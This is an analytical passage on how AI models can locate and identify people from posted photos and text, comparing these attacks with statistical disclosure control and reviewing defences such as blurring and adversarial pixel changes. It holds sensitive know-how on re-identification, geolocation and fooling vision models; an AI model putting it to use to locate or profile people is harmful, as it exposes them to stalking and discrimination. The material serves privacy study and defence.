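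The largest test of finding people's homes used text rather than photographs. Anthropic gave models a week of tweets from each of 1,697 people, collected in 2010, and let the models search the web. The best model's median error was 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City. At least one of six models came within 1 km of the person's home for 135 people, or 8%. Of these, 95 had mentioned a place such as a street, a venue or a student hall, and 17 had revealed their location through details such as slang or sports teams. The researchers considered the other 23 mostly lucky guesses. An intruder who ran all six models wouldn't know which answer to believe, so the 8% overstates how many homes they could find.

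An intruder can sometimes single someone out without knowing where they live. De Montjoye and colleagues found that a few places, with the times a person was there, can be enough to do this in phone records. Dated photos of a gym, a station and a café could provide the same information.

### Documented uses

Investigative journalists have long worked out where photos were taken to verify them. Postma and Ramalho found that the best AI models could narrow the search faster than a person under some conditions. They concluded that a human still has to check the answer, because none of the models came close to finding the exact spot every time.

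Stalkers used photos to find people before multimodal models existed. Luo and colleagues cite a 2019 report in The Times about a stalker who found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka's address from reflections in her eyes. They tested models on a similar task, using photos of reflections in glass and car bodies, and the models located only about 4% of these to within 564 m. The stalker was looking for one particular person and could put far more effort into a single picture than a model does in a benchmark. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in February 2026, warns that AI now makes covert surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) easier. Grainge and colleagues' universities collaborated on that project, so the report isn't fully independent of their study.

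Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* that the AI tool Raven, formerly GeoSpy, can match a photo of a room to a specific property on Airbnb or the American property site Zillow. The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office use it, according to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), which cites 404 Media.

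Raven's matches are closer to a linkage attack than to the reasoning about climate and road signs in the other tests, because the listing is a second source that has both a picture of the room and an address. If the kitchen had ever appeared in such a listing, its cupboards and window might be enough to locate it, even without the bag or the calendar. The address could still belong to a holiday flat where the poster spent one weekend.

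## Wrong matches and wrong inferences

An intruder who traces a kitchen photo to a flat the poster only rented for a weekend has the wrong address, and whoever is staying there now may get an unwelcome visitor. Statisticians have mostly studied how such errors harm the intruder, but the person wrongly picked out may suffer more.

### False matches

A false match links a record to the wrong person. Statisticians have long counted false matches alongside correct ones, because an intruder who can't tell them apart can't rely on any match. In the earlier example of British census records, researchers confirmed only eight of 219 unique matches. If the other 211 were wrong, an intruder with the list would have had about a 4% chance of being right about any given name. That doubt protects respondents because they can plausibly deny that a record is theirs.

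Some recent attacks are much more precise. Suppose an intruder runs an attack with 90% precision on an anonymous forum for people recovering from addiction and gets 10,000 matches, of which 9,000 are correct. A blackmailer who writes to all 10,000 people wastes only a tenth of the messages. But a journalist who wants to name one member in print would have to check the match first, because it has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

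The 1,000 wrongly matched people can lose a job offer or a friend over a forum they have never visited. Denying the match won't help much, because many of the 9,000 correctly matched people would deny it too. They also couldn't have prevented it by posting less on the forum. The attack probably matched them to the account because they share a job, town or interests with its real owner, which makes the mistake believable. The error also protects the real owner, who remains unnamed.

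Errors accumulate when the intruder also describes the person. Suppose the intruder infers a health condition from each account and is right 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the match and the condition are both right in 7,200 of the 10,000 cases. At least one is wrong in the other 2,800, although a few of the resulting statements will be true by coincidence.

### Sexual orientation and dating photos

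A model can also make a correct inference for a bad reason. The best-known dispute about this concerns *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018), which used 35,326 photos from an American dating site, all of white people. A neural network built to recognise faces converted the photos into numbers, and a second model learned to predict orientation from them. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the second model told them apart 81% of the time. For women, it did so 71% of the time. With five photos of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

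A model that received only the shape and position of facial features also did well. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

The percentages describe a choice between two people, one gay and one straight. Gay people are a minority, so most of the people that a model with the same ability flags as gay could be straight. Similarly, most people with gluten-free flour in their kitchens don't have coeliac disease. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) raised this objection, according to *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019). Gelman, Mattson and Simpson also suggested that such a model should be able to answer "unsure".

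People neglect base rates too. Leuner describes a 2010 study in which people estimated that 90% of the population was heterosexual, yet participants labelled only 60% of the faces they saw as heterosexual. If 90% of those faces were heterosexual, at least three-quarters of the "gay" labels were wrong.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that the model could have relied on how people presented themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions and found that straight women wore more make-up than lesbians, and that gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache.

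They then tried to tell lesbian and straight women apart from the survey answers alone. Using only whether each woman wore eyeshadow, they got 63% of pairs right. Adding six more questions, including ones about hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the neural network's 71%. Height, a physical trait on which the groups did differ, gave only 51%.

Camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape. A photo taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that straight men often take selfies this way. They also cited an earlier experiment in which people identified gay men's orientation from Facebook photos with 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% with photos that friends had posted.

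The survey shows that grooming and style could account for the result for women, but not that the network used them. The seven-question test also covered only women, and the network did better on men. The argument about camera angle has less support. Leuner measured head angle in another set of photos and found only weak correlations with sexual orientation, none above 0.16.

### Cues that hold in one dataset

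Leuner trained new versions of the models on 20,910 dating photos of people from many countries. With one photo per person, the main model scored 68% for men and 77% for women. So these photos also contained a signal, but this time women were easier to classify. The eyes were the most informative part of the face and the outline was among the least, whereas Wang and Kosinski had found the outline at least as informative as any other part. This difference weakens the case for a general hormonal effect on face shape, although the two groups also differed in age and ethnicity.

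Balancing the numbers of gay and straight men with beards, or with glasses, hardly reduced the model's accuracy, so neither feature alone explains that accuracy. Even when Leuner shrank each photo to five by five pixels, too coarse to show a face, a model scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the 2018 study, showed in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Wang, 2022) that a model could beat chance using only a thin border of background around the face, or only three numbers giving the brightness of the image's colours.

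Glasses are an example of an unreliable cue. In Leuner's data, 20% of gay women and 4% of straight women wore them, so seeing glasses on a woman multiplied the odds that she was gay by five. Among men, 20% of both groups wore them, so glasses gave no information about a man's orientation. Yet glasses were visible in the composite picture of gay men in Wang and Kosinski's study. A model that learned from those photos to associate glasses with gay men would have gained nothing from the association in Leuner's data, and would have wrongly shifted its guesses about straight men with glasses toward "gay".

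In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that happens to work in its training data. Leuner suggests that differences in brightness could come from make-up, studio lighting or the way different websites compress images. If most of the gay men's photos came from a site that brightened them, a model could score well just by recognising the site. The cue would be useless for holiday photos posted elsewhere. A hospital lanyard is a better cue because hospitals give lanyards to their staff, so the connection should hold in other towns and on other websites.

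To find out whether a cue holds generally, researchers need to train a model on one set of photos and test it on another. Wang and Kosinski tested their model on Facebook photos of openly gay men, and it worked. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that people had chosen and posted the photos in both sets, so the same habits of presentation could appear in each. Leuner retrained the models on a second dataset, which shows that both datasets contain a signal but not that one rule works for both.

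An intruder targeting users of the original dating site wouldn't need a rule that works beyond that site. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concern remains even if the model only detects style. Leuner notes that at least eight countries punished homosexuality or homosexual acts with death. People wrongly labelled gay in those countries could be in as much danger as those labelled correctly.

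### Answers and reasons in 508 videos

A multimodal model can explain its guesses, but the explanations may not show what the guesses are based on. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already published online. Models inferred seven attributes of each video's creator, and 60 human judges did the same for ten videos each.

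The best models were more accurate than the judges on every attribute when they gave an answer, but they often answered "unknown". The table lists the most accurate model for each attribute and also shows its correct answers as a share of all videos.

| Attribute | Model accuracy when it answered | Model answered "unknown" | Model right, of all videos | Judges right, of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
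| Gender | 88% | 57% | 38% | 67% |
| Age | 73% | 34% | 48% | 56% |
| Education | 57% | 29% | 41% | 38% |
| Marital status | 88% | 90% | 9% | 48% |
| Income | 58% | 71% | 17% | 23% |
| Location | 45% | 70% | 13% | 21% |
| Occupation | 68% | 57% | 29% | 30% |

The judges almost always guessed, except about location, so their accuracy includes difficult videos that the models skipped. A fairer comparison would score the judges and the models on the same videos. Still, an intruder with thousands of accounts to search may prefer a model that answers rarely and is usually right.

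The judges had their own stereotypes. They attributed 16% of the videos to people in marketing or sales, but the true figure was about 2%. They would also have done better on marital status by always answering "single", which was correct for 52% of the videos.

To test the reasons the models gave for their inferences, Zhang and colleagues asked which objects each inference was based on and how much each object had contributed. They then hid every object of one type and ran the inference again. Hiding people reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points for occupation, 6 for age and 5 for gender. Hiding televisions reduced accuracy for income by 5 points. For gender, the reported contributions matched the measured effects of hiding objects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.35 for occupation and 0.17 for location, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance.

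Phones were the clearest mismatch. The model rated their contribution to its location guesses at 93%, but hiding them made those guesses more accurate by almost 9 points. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanations are unreliable. The change in accuracy also suggests that the phones did influence the guesses. The explanation may therefore have correctly identified phones as something the model used, but wrongly presented them as good evidence. Someone checking the model's reasons would need to test both whether the model used a detail and whether that detail was good evidence.

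### Guesses without evidence

Models sometimes describe a person from almost no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models 212 questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, social status and education, and whether they lived in a town or the country. The questions contained no personal details, so the researchers counted only a refusal to guess as correct.

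GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Most models that guessed tended to describe the writer as male, white, urban, well educated and of high social status. When they guessed "female", they often cited empathy, caregiving or careful planning. For the cruise question, one model chose "female" because it associated women with planning holidays in advance.

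The prompt asked for a guess, so the results show how readily models speculate when told to. Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guesses affect ordinary answers by comparing three models' plain answers with versions written for a man and for a woman. The plain answers were only slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed.

Nobody recorded who wrote the questions, so the number of correct guesses is unknown. Many might have been right, because "urban" describes most Americans. Stereotypes can produce correct answers when they reflect real population patterns, but then the errors always fall on people who don't fit the stereotype. Suppose 900 of a region's 1,000 nurses are women. A model that answers "female" whenever it detects a nurse's lanyard is right 90% of the time, the same as an imputation baseline, but wrong about all 100 men.

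The bias toward high social status also appears with photos. Liu and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o placed PAPI's volunteers in higher socioeconomic classes disproportionately often, though they give no figures. The bias may come from the models, as the text-only results suggest, or from the photos, because people photograph restaurant meals more often than unpaid bills. Either way, fraudsters looking for wealthy targets could pick someone on a low income.

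### What abstaining would change

When Panda and colleagues instructed the models to abstain, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, although some models continued to guess about education. A chatbot's operator could protect its users by including such an instruction, but this would do little against an intruder, who writes the prompt and can leave the instruction out.

An intruder also has reasons to want a model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In the video study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence about gender correlated with its accuracy when it was given selected frames (0.63) but not the whole video (−0.04). One Qwen model tended to be more confident about occupation when it was wrong. The human judges' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

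Suppose the 10,000 forum matches came with reliable confidence scores, with half of them 99% likely to be right and the other half 81%, so that the average is still 90%. An intruder could reject the less likely half, much as Lermen and colleagues' attack rejects unconvincing matches. The intruder would then wrongly name 50 people instead of 1,000, and correctly name 4,950 instead of 9,000. Those 4,950 are worse off than before, because they can no longer plausibly say the match is a mistake.

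Calibration alone wouldn't help the male nurses. A model that is 90% confident that each nurse is a woman is perfectly calibrated and still wrong about all 100 men. If it answered only when at least 95% confident, it would leave all 1,000 nurses unlabelled unless their photos contained better evidence than a lanyard.

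## Where the tabular account stops fitting

A model that takes every nurse for a woman fills in one cell of an imaginary table wrongly. Statisticians know how to deal with wrong cells. If a photo differed from a row of microdata only in having more of them, the measures and remedies of disclosure control might still apply to it, which was the last of the five claims behind treating a post as a row. Someone who rejects that claim can point to six differences:

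1. A photo has no fixed columns, so nobody can list its quasi-identifiers in advance.
2. It belongs to no closed table, so an analyst can estimate how many people fit it but can't count them.
3. The intruder's auxiliary information sits in a model's weights and search tools, and it keeps growing after the photo goes up.
4. The attribute values are guesses, so errors enter before any matching begins.
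5. No agency decides on the release.
6. Intruder effort, which agencies counted as protection, has become cheap.

Statistical agencies had already met some version of nearly all these differences in their own files. A difference counts against the claim only if it goes beyond what the agencies faced and stops one of their measures from working.

### No fixed columns

After deleting the names, the clinic had a file with four columns, which it could consider one by one. The kitchen photo has a bag, a lanyard and a calendar, but perhaps also a distinctive tile, a view from the window and a reflection in the kettle. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in court judgments, where the number of someone's convictions or a place they once visited can help to identify them, and it treats the possible types of quasi-identifier as unbounded.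 American health privacy rules list 18 types of identifying information, but software that works from fixed categories misses details such as a person's appearance or profession. It also deletes harmless dates and places.

The Netflix Prize attack had already shown that a fixed list of quasi-identifiers is unreliable, since it used whichever films the intruder happened to know about. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009), Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote that "any element can be identifying in combination with others" and called the split between identifying and non-identifying attributes a mistake. In disclosure control, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues respond to this problem by advising publishers to treat every attribute as a quasi-identifier unless they are certain that no intruder could use it. Cohen observes that this removes the criticism by definition. Disclosure control can also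 work without fixed columns. *Anonymizing Unstructured Data* (2008) adapts k-anonymity to records that are sets of items, like the contents of shopping baskets, on the premise that such data have no clear line between private attributes and quasi-identifiers.

Any value in a sparse dataset can identify someone, but a publisher of shopping-basket data can still go through all the values because the items are already recorded separately. The contents of a photo can't be fully listed. In a photo of a kitchen, the calendar is one item, and so are the month it is open at, the handwriting on it and its place next to somebody's shopping list. Someone posting the photo who is advised to treat everything as a quasi-identifier therefore has no list to work through.

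### No closed table

Agencies seldom hold a closed table of the population either, so they can't tell directly which of the unique records in a survey are also unique outside it. Shlomo gives two standard measures of this risk. Let f be the number of people in the sample with some combination of quasi-identifiers, and F the number in the population. Then

τ₁ = the number of combinations with f = 1 and F = 1

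τ₂ = the sum of 1/F over all combinations with f = 1.

Suppose three records are each unique in a survey, but match one, four and twenty people in the population, respectively. Then τ₁ is 1, because only the first record is also unique in the population. τ₂ is 1 + 1/4 + 1/20 = 1.3, so an intruder who linked each record to a random person who matches it would be right 1.3 times on average.

The agency doesn't know F, so it has to estimate it. One common method assumes that population counts follow a Poisson distribution and uses the sample to estimate how the expected count depends on age, occupation and the other columns. BRANCH also estimates how many people fit a description, so posts and surveys are alike in requiring an estimate.

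The agency has a sample to estimate from, though. It drew the sample by a known rule, asked everybody the same questions, and can check how well its model fits the answers. There is no such sample of people who own a hospital lanyard, have a child at a particular school and have just finished a run of night shifts. An analyst has to combine percentages from separate sources and guess how they are related, which is why the estimates for the lanyard and the calendar ranged from 6 to 120 people.

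An intruder with a particular list can count again. A school secretary with a friend in the hospital's staff office could compare their lists and count the people on both. That number would apply only to what the secretary and the friend could do, just as the shortlists that Huang and colleagues calculate apply to one specified attacker. For a photo, then, k is either a rough estimate or a count that depends on which list the intruder has.

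### Auxiliary information that keeps growing

Before it releases a hospital file, an agency can buy the voter list an intruder would use and try to match the records itself. It can't inspect a model's training data in the same way, and some of the models Wen and Li tested named people from memory.

Search tools add to what the model knows. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, working without tools, had a median error of 5.46 km on DoxBench, the photo set Luo and colleagues assembled. With web search and a zoom tool, the median error was 1.09 km on a subset of people photographed at private homes around the country. The photos in the two tests differed, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. The poster also has to worry about what later tools could find. If the hospital puts up a staff page next year, a tool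 could use it to identify a kitchen that no stranger could have located on the day of the post.

Agencies have never fully known what data intruders hold, either. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe a project that collected the forms on which organisations ask for personal details, such as loyalty card applications, to work out which columns private databases contain. Doing this by hand took so long that they thought it practical for little besides a census.

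Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever an intruder knows now or finds out later. Lermen and colleagues group it with k-anonymity as a framework that assumes an intruder relies on direct matching or statistical queries, but its guarantee also holds however the intruder uses the published output. Differential privacy is feasible only for statistics about many people, because the output must depend very little on any one person's record.

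Suppose a database contains only the kitchen photo, and a system publishes a recognisable version of it 90% of the time. At ε = 0.1, differential privacy requires the system to publish the same picture at least 0.9 / 1.105 = 81% of the time when the database is empty. It could do that only if it had the picture from another source. Differential privacy lets a researcher safely publish the share of kitchens that contain a hospital lanyard, but it can't protect a photo of a single kitchen that the owner wants friends to recognise.

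Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer mention another way to avoid guessing what an intruder knows, which is to assume a "maximum-knowledge intruder" who holds both the original file and the protected one and tries to match their records. This tests how well a publisher has disguised the data, so it doesn't apply to most social media photos, which people post undisguised.

### Values that are already guesses

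Someone has to interpret the lanyard in the kitchen photo to infer "hospital worker". *Who Can See Through You?* grades such inferences on a five-step scale, from very strong, where the image reveals the attribute outright, to very weak, where it contains no stable sign of it. The printed name is very strong evidence of which hospital the lanyard came from, but perhaps only medium evidence of the poster's job. A table that records only "hospital worker" omits this difference in strength.

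People don't always agree on whether an image supports an inference. Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked 17 people to check 65 images for the 22 attributes in their scheme, with two or three people per image, and the checkers agreed on 87% of the answers. On attributes that become risky in combination, such as age, occupation and location clues, they agreed on 80%, and the AI models matched people's answers less than 60% of the time. Models also make mistakes when they only have to read. In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, no model extracted more than 56% of the private details exactly, though refusals counted as failures.

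A single misread value can make an exact join fail, but survey files contain errors too, and statisticians have long allowed for them. Shlomo cites risk measures that account for both mistaken answers and the agency's deliberate changes. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer point out that someone who finds a person's job on social media still has to decide how the target file would have coded it. *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*, an early version of the Netflix paper, explains that intruders don't need an exact join, because in sparse data the right record can stand out despite some mistakes.

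Lermen and colleagues made the Netflix method more forgiving still, because a language model had to estimate film ratings and dates from people's comments. For each film that two profiles share, their version calculates

similarity = exp(−rating difference / 2) × exp(−days apart / 80).

If the ratings are one point apart and the dates 40 days apart, each factor is 0.61, and the film still counts 37% as much as a perfect match.

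Allowances like this work best when the errors are unrelated, because random mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong person. In the kitchen photo, the errors may all have one cause. Suppose the poster's partner works at the hospital, and the poster wrote "finally off nights" to celebrate the partner's new shifts. The lanyard, the night work and the school all fit the partner. An intruder who assumed they described the poster would find a very close match to the partner's record and give the poster the wrong name, and the high score would make the mistake harder to notice. Existing error models can handle noisy values, but they also need an assumption about whom the values describe.

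### Nobody decides on the release

Shlomo describes how an agency can check a newly requested census table against earlier ones and restrict detailed survey files to researchers who apply for a licence. In the kitchen example, the poster chooses the picture, the platform sets the default audience, the hospital publishes its staff page and the school publishes its term dates, but none of them checks what the four reveal together.

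Their interests also differ. The child whose school is on the fridge had no say in the post, and the partner may not have either. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* notes a similar conflict over a link between two accounts, which one person may consider public and the other private. Posters want their friends to learn something from a post, but they may also worry about what others do with it. In a survey of 569 people for *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, 82.6% were at least somewhat concerned that others would use their public information to infer private facts or make money.

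The single trusted agency has become less typical of ordinary data too. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer observe that so many organisations now collect personal data that people can't trust them all to protect it. One remedy that requires no agency is for people to mask their own data before handing it over. This works for methods that add random noise, but not for k-anonymity, because a person working alone can't tell whether k − 1 other people have matching records.

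Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe a cooperative scheme that gets around this. People share their quasi-identifiers and form groups of k. They submit their sensitive values through an anonymous channel, labelled only with the group's number. Everyone in a group has a reason to keep the others hidden, because each person identified leaves the rest with fewer people to hide among. People who post photos have no such common interest. The hospital wants patients to recognise its staff, and a friend who tags the poster at a leaving party wants the poster to see it.

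Photos differ from published tabular data mainly in that many people release related material without coordinating, so no one can apply a threshold such as k = 5 to the total. Nobody can recall copies of a photo once it is posted, but this is a weaker point of difference, since nobody can recall a published file either.

### Cheap intruders

Agencies sometimes hire people to attack their data. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe one such test, in which gathering information on 100 individuals took about three person-months, or nearly five hours per person at 160 working hours a month.

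*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) gave an AI agent simulated location traces, modelled on consenting participants, and let it search public web pages. The agent identified the person in 72% of the cases where an unambiguous answer was possible. On average, an attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24, so 100 attempts would cost $224, and an intruder could run them all at once. The human team gathered facts about people it had already chosen, while the agent had to work out who somebody was, but the difference in cost is too large for this to account for all of it.

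Agencies' existing tests can account for attacks that take less effort. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, asks data holders to consider a "motivated intruder", someone who wants to identify a person in the data and uses any means reasonably likely to be available. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) reports such a test on search data anonymised for the European Union's Digital Markets Act. An independent team ran one attack starting from a known person and another starting from records in the file, then scaled the attacks up by automating the online lookups.

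The concept of a motivated intruder still works, but conclusions based on how much work an intruder used to need no longer hold. When an intruder needed five hours per person, most people who post everyday photos were protected because nobody had reason to spend that long on them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* urges the disclosure control community to treat AI agents as a real threat, not a hypothetical one.

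### The model as table-maker

These differences would matter much less if a multimodal model simply turned the photo into a table and the old linkage attack followed. Sun and colleagues express this idea as two functions. The first, Φ, takes raw images and text and returns a set of attributes. The second, Ψ, takes those attributes, along with the model's reasoning about context, and returns a person or nobody. The intruder succeeds when

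Ψ(Φ(photo)) = the right person.

Φ puts the contents of photos into columns, as a survey form does with answers, and Ψ is the linkage attack. On this reading, photos were safe only because nobody had tabulated their contents, and everything statisticians know about linkage applies once a model has done so.

Much of the kitchen example fits the tabular account. The bag gives a value for "region", the lanyard for "employer" and the calendar for "child's school". Each value rules out people who don't match it, and the intruder compares the rest with a staff directory. Errors in the values lower the chance of a match, as they would in a data file.

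The caption fits the tabular account less well. On its own, "finally off nights" could refer to shifts or to a baby. The lanyard makes shift work more likely, because hospitals run at night. The school calendar makes a baby slightly less likely, since the only child the photo gives evidence of is older. A model that converted the objects into values one at a time would have to settle the caption's meaning before considering the other objects. Pilán and colleagues make a similar criticism of an older family of text anonymisation methods, which treat a document as a collection of terms and ignore how the context changes what each term means.

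Relations between photos can matter too, and Liu and colleagues' HolmesEye system looks for them before it draws up a profile. If the same chipped mug appears in a photo of someone's kitchen and in a picture on a colleague's account, the two people may live together. A table column recording whether each person owns a mug would not reveal that connection.

Any conclusion can go into a column once somebody has reached it, so a defender of the table-maker reading could add columns for "recently stopped working nights" and "shares a home with". But the intruder has to finish the table before matching starts, and so has to choose which details to record without knowing which ones will separate the candidates. A model can start matching first and then choose which details to look for. If the candidates are two nurses who both have a child at the school, it can return to the photo and check whether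 the window looks out on a garden or a car park.

Lermen and colleagues' experiments give some evidence of how much information a table loses. Their adapted Netflix attack used only 332 yes-or-no attributes, yet it ranked the right Hacker News account first for 5.1% of people. That is far better than chance, so the table kept a good deal of useful information. But at high precision the attack identified almost nobody, while the full language-model attack identified nearly half. The language-model attack also extracted a profile first, but wrote it in prose, so the prose kept more useful information than those 332 columns did. A better choice of columns might have narrowed the gap.

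The paper's film experiment looks like a fairer test, but the language models, which also did better here, may have had more information. According to the paper, both methods received the same titles, estimated ratings and dates, and differed only in how they matched them. But the paper also describes a final check against each user's "full profile text", and its illustration depends on a comment about a rooftop fight, which fits none of the three columns. A cleaner experiment would use the same photos and candidates throughout, and give the model either the photos or only a table it had made from them.

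Privacy researchers knew before multimodal models existed that people can be identified from their relations, without a table of attributes. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched the network of who followed whom on Twitter to the network of contacts on Flickr. The Twitter network came without names or other personal attributes, so a table of them would have been empty. The method started from 150 accounts already matched across the two sites and worked outwards through their connections. Among about 27,000 people known to use both sites, it identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, in a score that gave more weight to well-connected accounts. In 41% of the wrong matches, it picked someone directly connected to the right person.

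The table-maker reading is therefore more reliable for showing that a poster can be identified than for showing that they can't. If a few correctly read values single out the poster, the photo does too, because it contains at least that much information. But if the values fit thirty people, the photo may still fit only one, because it also contains details and relations that the table leaves out.

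### Which concepts carry over

Most of the measures used in disclosure control can still describe the risk from a photo, though often only as estimates. The guarantees of disclosure control mostly fail, because they depend on a publisher who holds many people's records and can change them before release.

| Concept | Carries over? | What happens to it with photos |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure | Whole | The definitions concern what an intruder learns, so the form of the data doesn't matter |
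| Difference between being unique and being identified | Whole | An intruder still needs a source that gives a name |
| Imputation baseline | Whole | The question is still how well someone could guess without the photo |
| False matches, precision and recall | Whole | Researchers can calculate them wherever they know the right answers |
| Quasi-identifier | Altered | Any detail or relation can serve, and nobody can list them all |
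| Equivalence class and its size, k | Altered | An analyst estimates k, or counts it against one intruder's list |
| Auxiliary information | Altered | It includes what a model learned in training and what its tools can find later |
| Linkage attack | Altered | The model can return to the photo while it compares candidates |
| Measurement error | Altered | Several errors can share a cause and point to the same wrong person |
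| Motivated intruder | Altered | The test stays the same, but an attempt costs minutes and a few dollars |
| Protection from sampling | Not at all, on a known person's account | The intruder already knows whose data they are looking at |
| k-anonymity as a guarantee | Not at all, for a single post | The poster has no k − 1 matching records to publish alongside it |
| Differential privacy | Not at all, for a single recognisable photo | It can still protect statistics computed from many photos |
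| One publisher who checks the whole release | Not at all | Posters, friends, employers and schools publish separately |

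## Protections carried over from statistics to images

Statisticians can make a risky file safer by deleting values, coarsening them, adding errors, restricting queries or reviewing the file before release. Each method has a counterpart for photos and captions.

| In a data file | For photos and captions | Who applies it | Does it cover photos already online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Blur, remove or replace an object | Poster | No |
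| Perturbation | Alter pixels, or plant false details | Poster or platform | No |
| Generalisation | Give a coarser answer | Model provider | Yes, with that provider's model |
| Query control | Refuse to answer | Model provider | Yes, with that provider's model |
| Disclosure review | Warn or rewrite before posting | Poster | No |

Editing a photo protects only the edited copy. If a company changes how its model answers, it protects every photo anyone shows to that model, including ones that are ten years old, but an intruder can use a different model.

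### Removing or replacing objects

The poster could blur the lanyard in the kitchen photo, crop it out or have an image editor paint a plain door over it. Shi and colleagues tested this kind of suppression on their 525 outdoor photos, using a model to find the objects that revealed the location and an image editor to remove them. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% of the original photos within 1 km and still placed 10.9% of the edited ones. Within 25 km, the share fell only from 48.4% to 44.0%.

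Removing one clue often fails because others point the same way. Suppose the poster blurs only the lanyard. The school's name is still visible on the calendar, which gives away the town. In the invented town used earlier, 12% of the 60,000 adults have a child at primary school, and one in twelve of them uses this school, so 600 adults fit these clues, compared with thirty when the lanyard was visible. But the caption still reads "finally off nights". If one in 500 adults has just stopped working nights, the expected number who fit falls to 1.2, compared with 0.6 before the blurring. To get back to 600, the poster would have to remove the caption too.

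The caption also still gives some evidence of the job. In this town, 3% of adults work at the hospital, and 2% of those workers have just stopped working nights, compared with 0.2% of all adults. So 30% of adults who have just stopped working nights work at the hospital (0.03 × 0.02 / 0.002), ten times the share among all adults.

A blur can itself reveal information. A blurred patch hanging from a door handle suggests that the person who posted the photo wanted to hide something there, much as the "any" in the clinic's sex column revealed that one of its patients was a woman.

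*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests software that replaces large parts of a photo, repainting houses, trees and plants to suggest another region or country. Before the repainting, five commercial models named the right country every time they gave a usable answer. Afterwards they named the right country 50% to 85% of the time and the right state 50% to 73% of the time. The photos came from the California set that Luo and colleagues assembled, so a model that answered "United States" by default would have been right about the country. Ordinary repainting software hid the state better but did more visible damage to the photos.

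### Changing the pixels

The main method in Wang and colleagues' system makes changes that people can hardly see, and repainting is optional. Small changes to many pixels can greatly shift the numbers a model computes from a photo. Statisticians also add small errors to data, but they want to mislead any reader about individual records, whereas the errors in a photo are meant to mislead only a machine.

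The designer of such a method usually can't see inside the commercial models an intruder would use, so has to fit the changes to a stand-in. GeoShield, an earlier method, relies on general-purpose models that match images with text. Wang and colleagues used GeoCLIP, a model trained to match photos with coordinates. They pick a false location, G′, and have an image generator rebuild the photo in small steps. At each step they nudge the result to increase

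similarity = V(photo) · L(G′) / (|V(photo)| × |L(G′)|),

where V and L are the lists of numbers that GeoCLIP assigns to the photo and to the location. Two further terms penalise rough patches and shifted edges, which keeps the picture looking natural.

They then tested whether changes fitted to GeoCLIP would mislead five commercial models. They also tested GeoShield and ReasonBreak, which pushes parts of an image towards misleading concepts. The table shows the share of photos each model placed within 1 km.

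| Model | Unprotected | GeoShield | ReasonBreak | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 10.8% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

GeoShield roughly halved GPT-5's success at locating photos but hardly affected Claude's. On a separate set of street views, GPT-4.1 did slightly better with GeoShield's changes than without them, apparently by a single photo. The newer method transferred better to all five models, though its designers ran the comparison.

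It mostly hides the street but not the city. GPT-5 still placed 33% of the protected photos within 25 km, down from 59%, and Gemini placed 46%, down from 61%. Gemini's mean error rose from 31 km to 343 km, but its median rose only from 18 km to 26 km, so a few very distant guesses account for most of the increase. Hiding the street still helps a good deal. For the nurse's front garden, it would raise the number of people who fit from probably one to about two dozen.

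Three evaluators gave the altered photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the originals. The method takes about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield.

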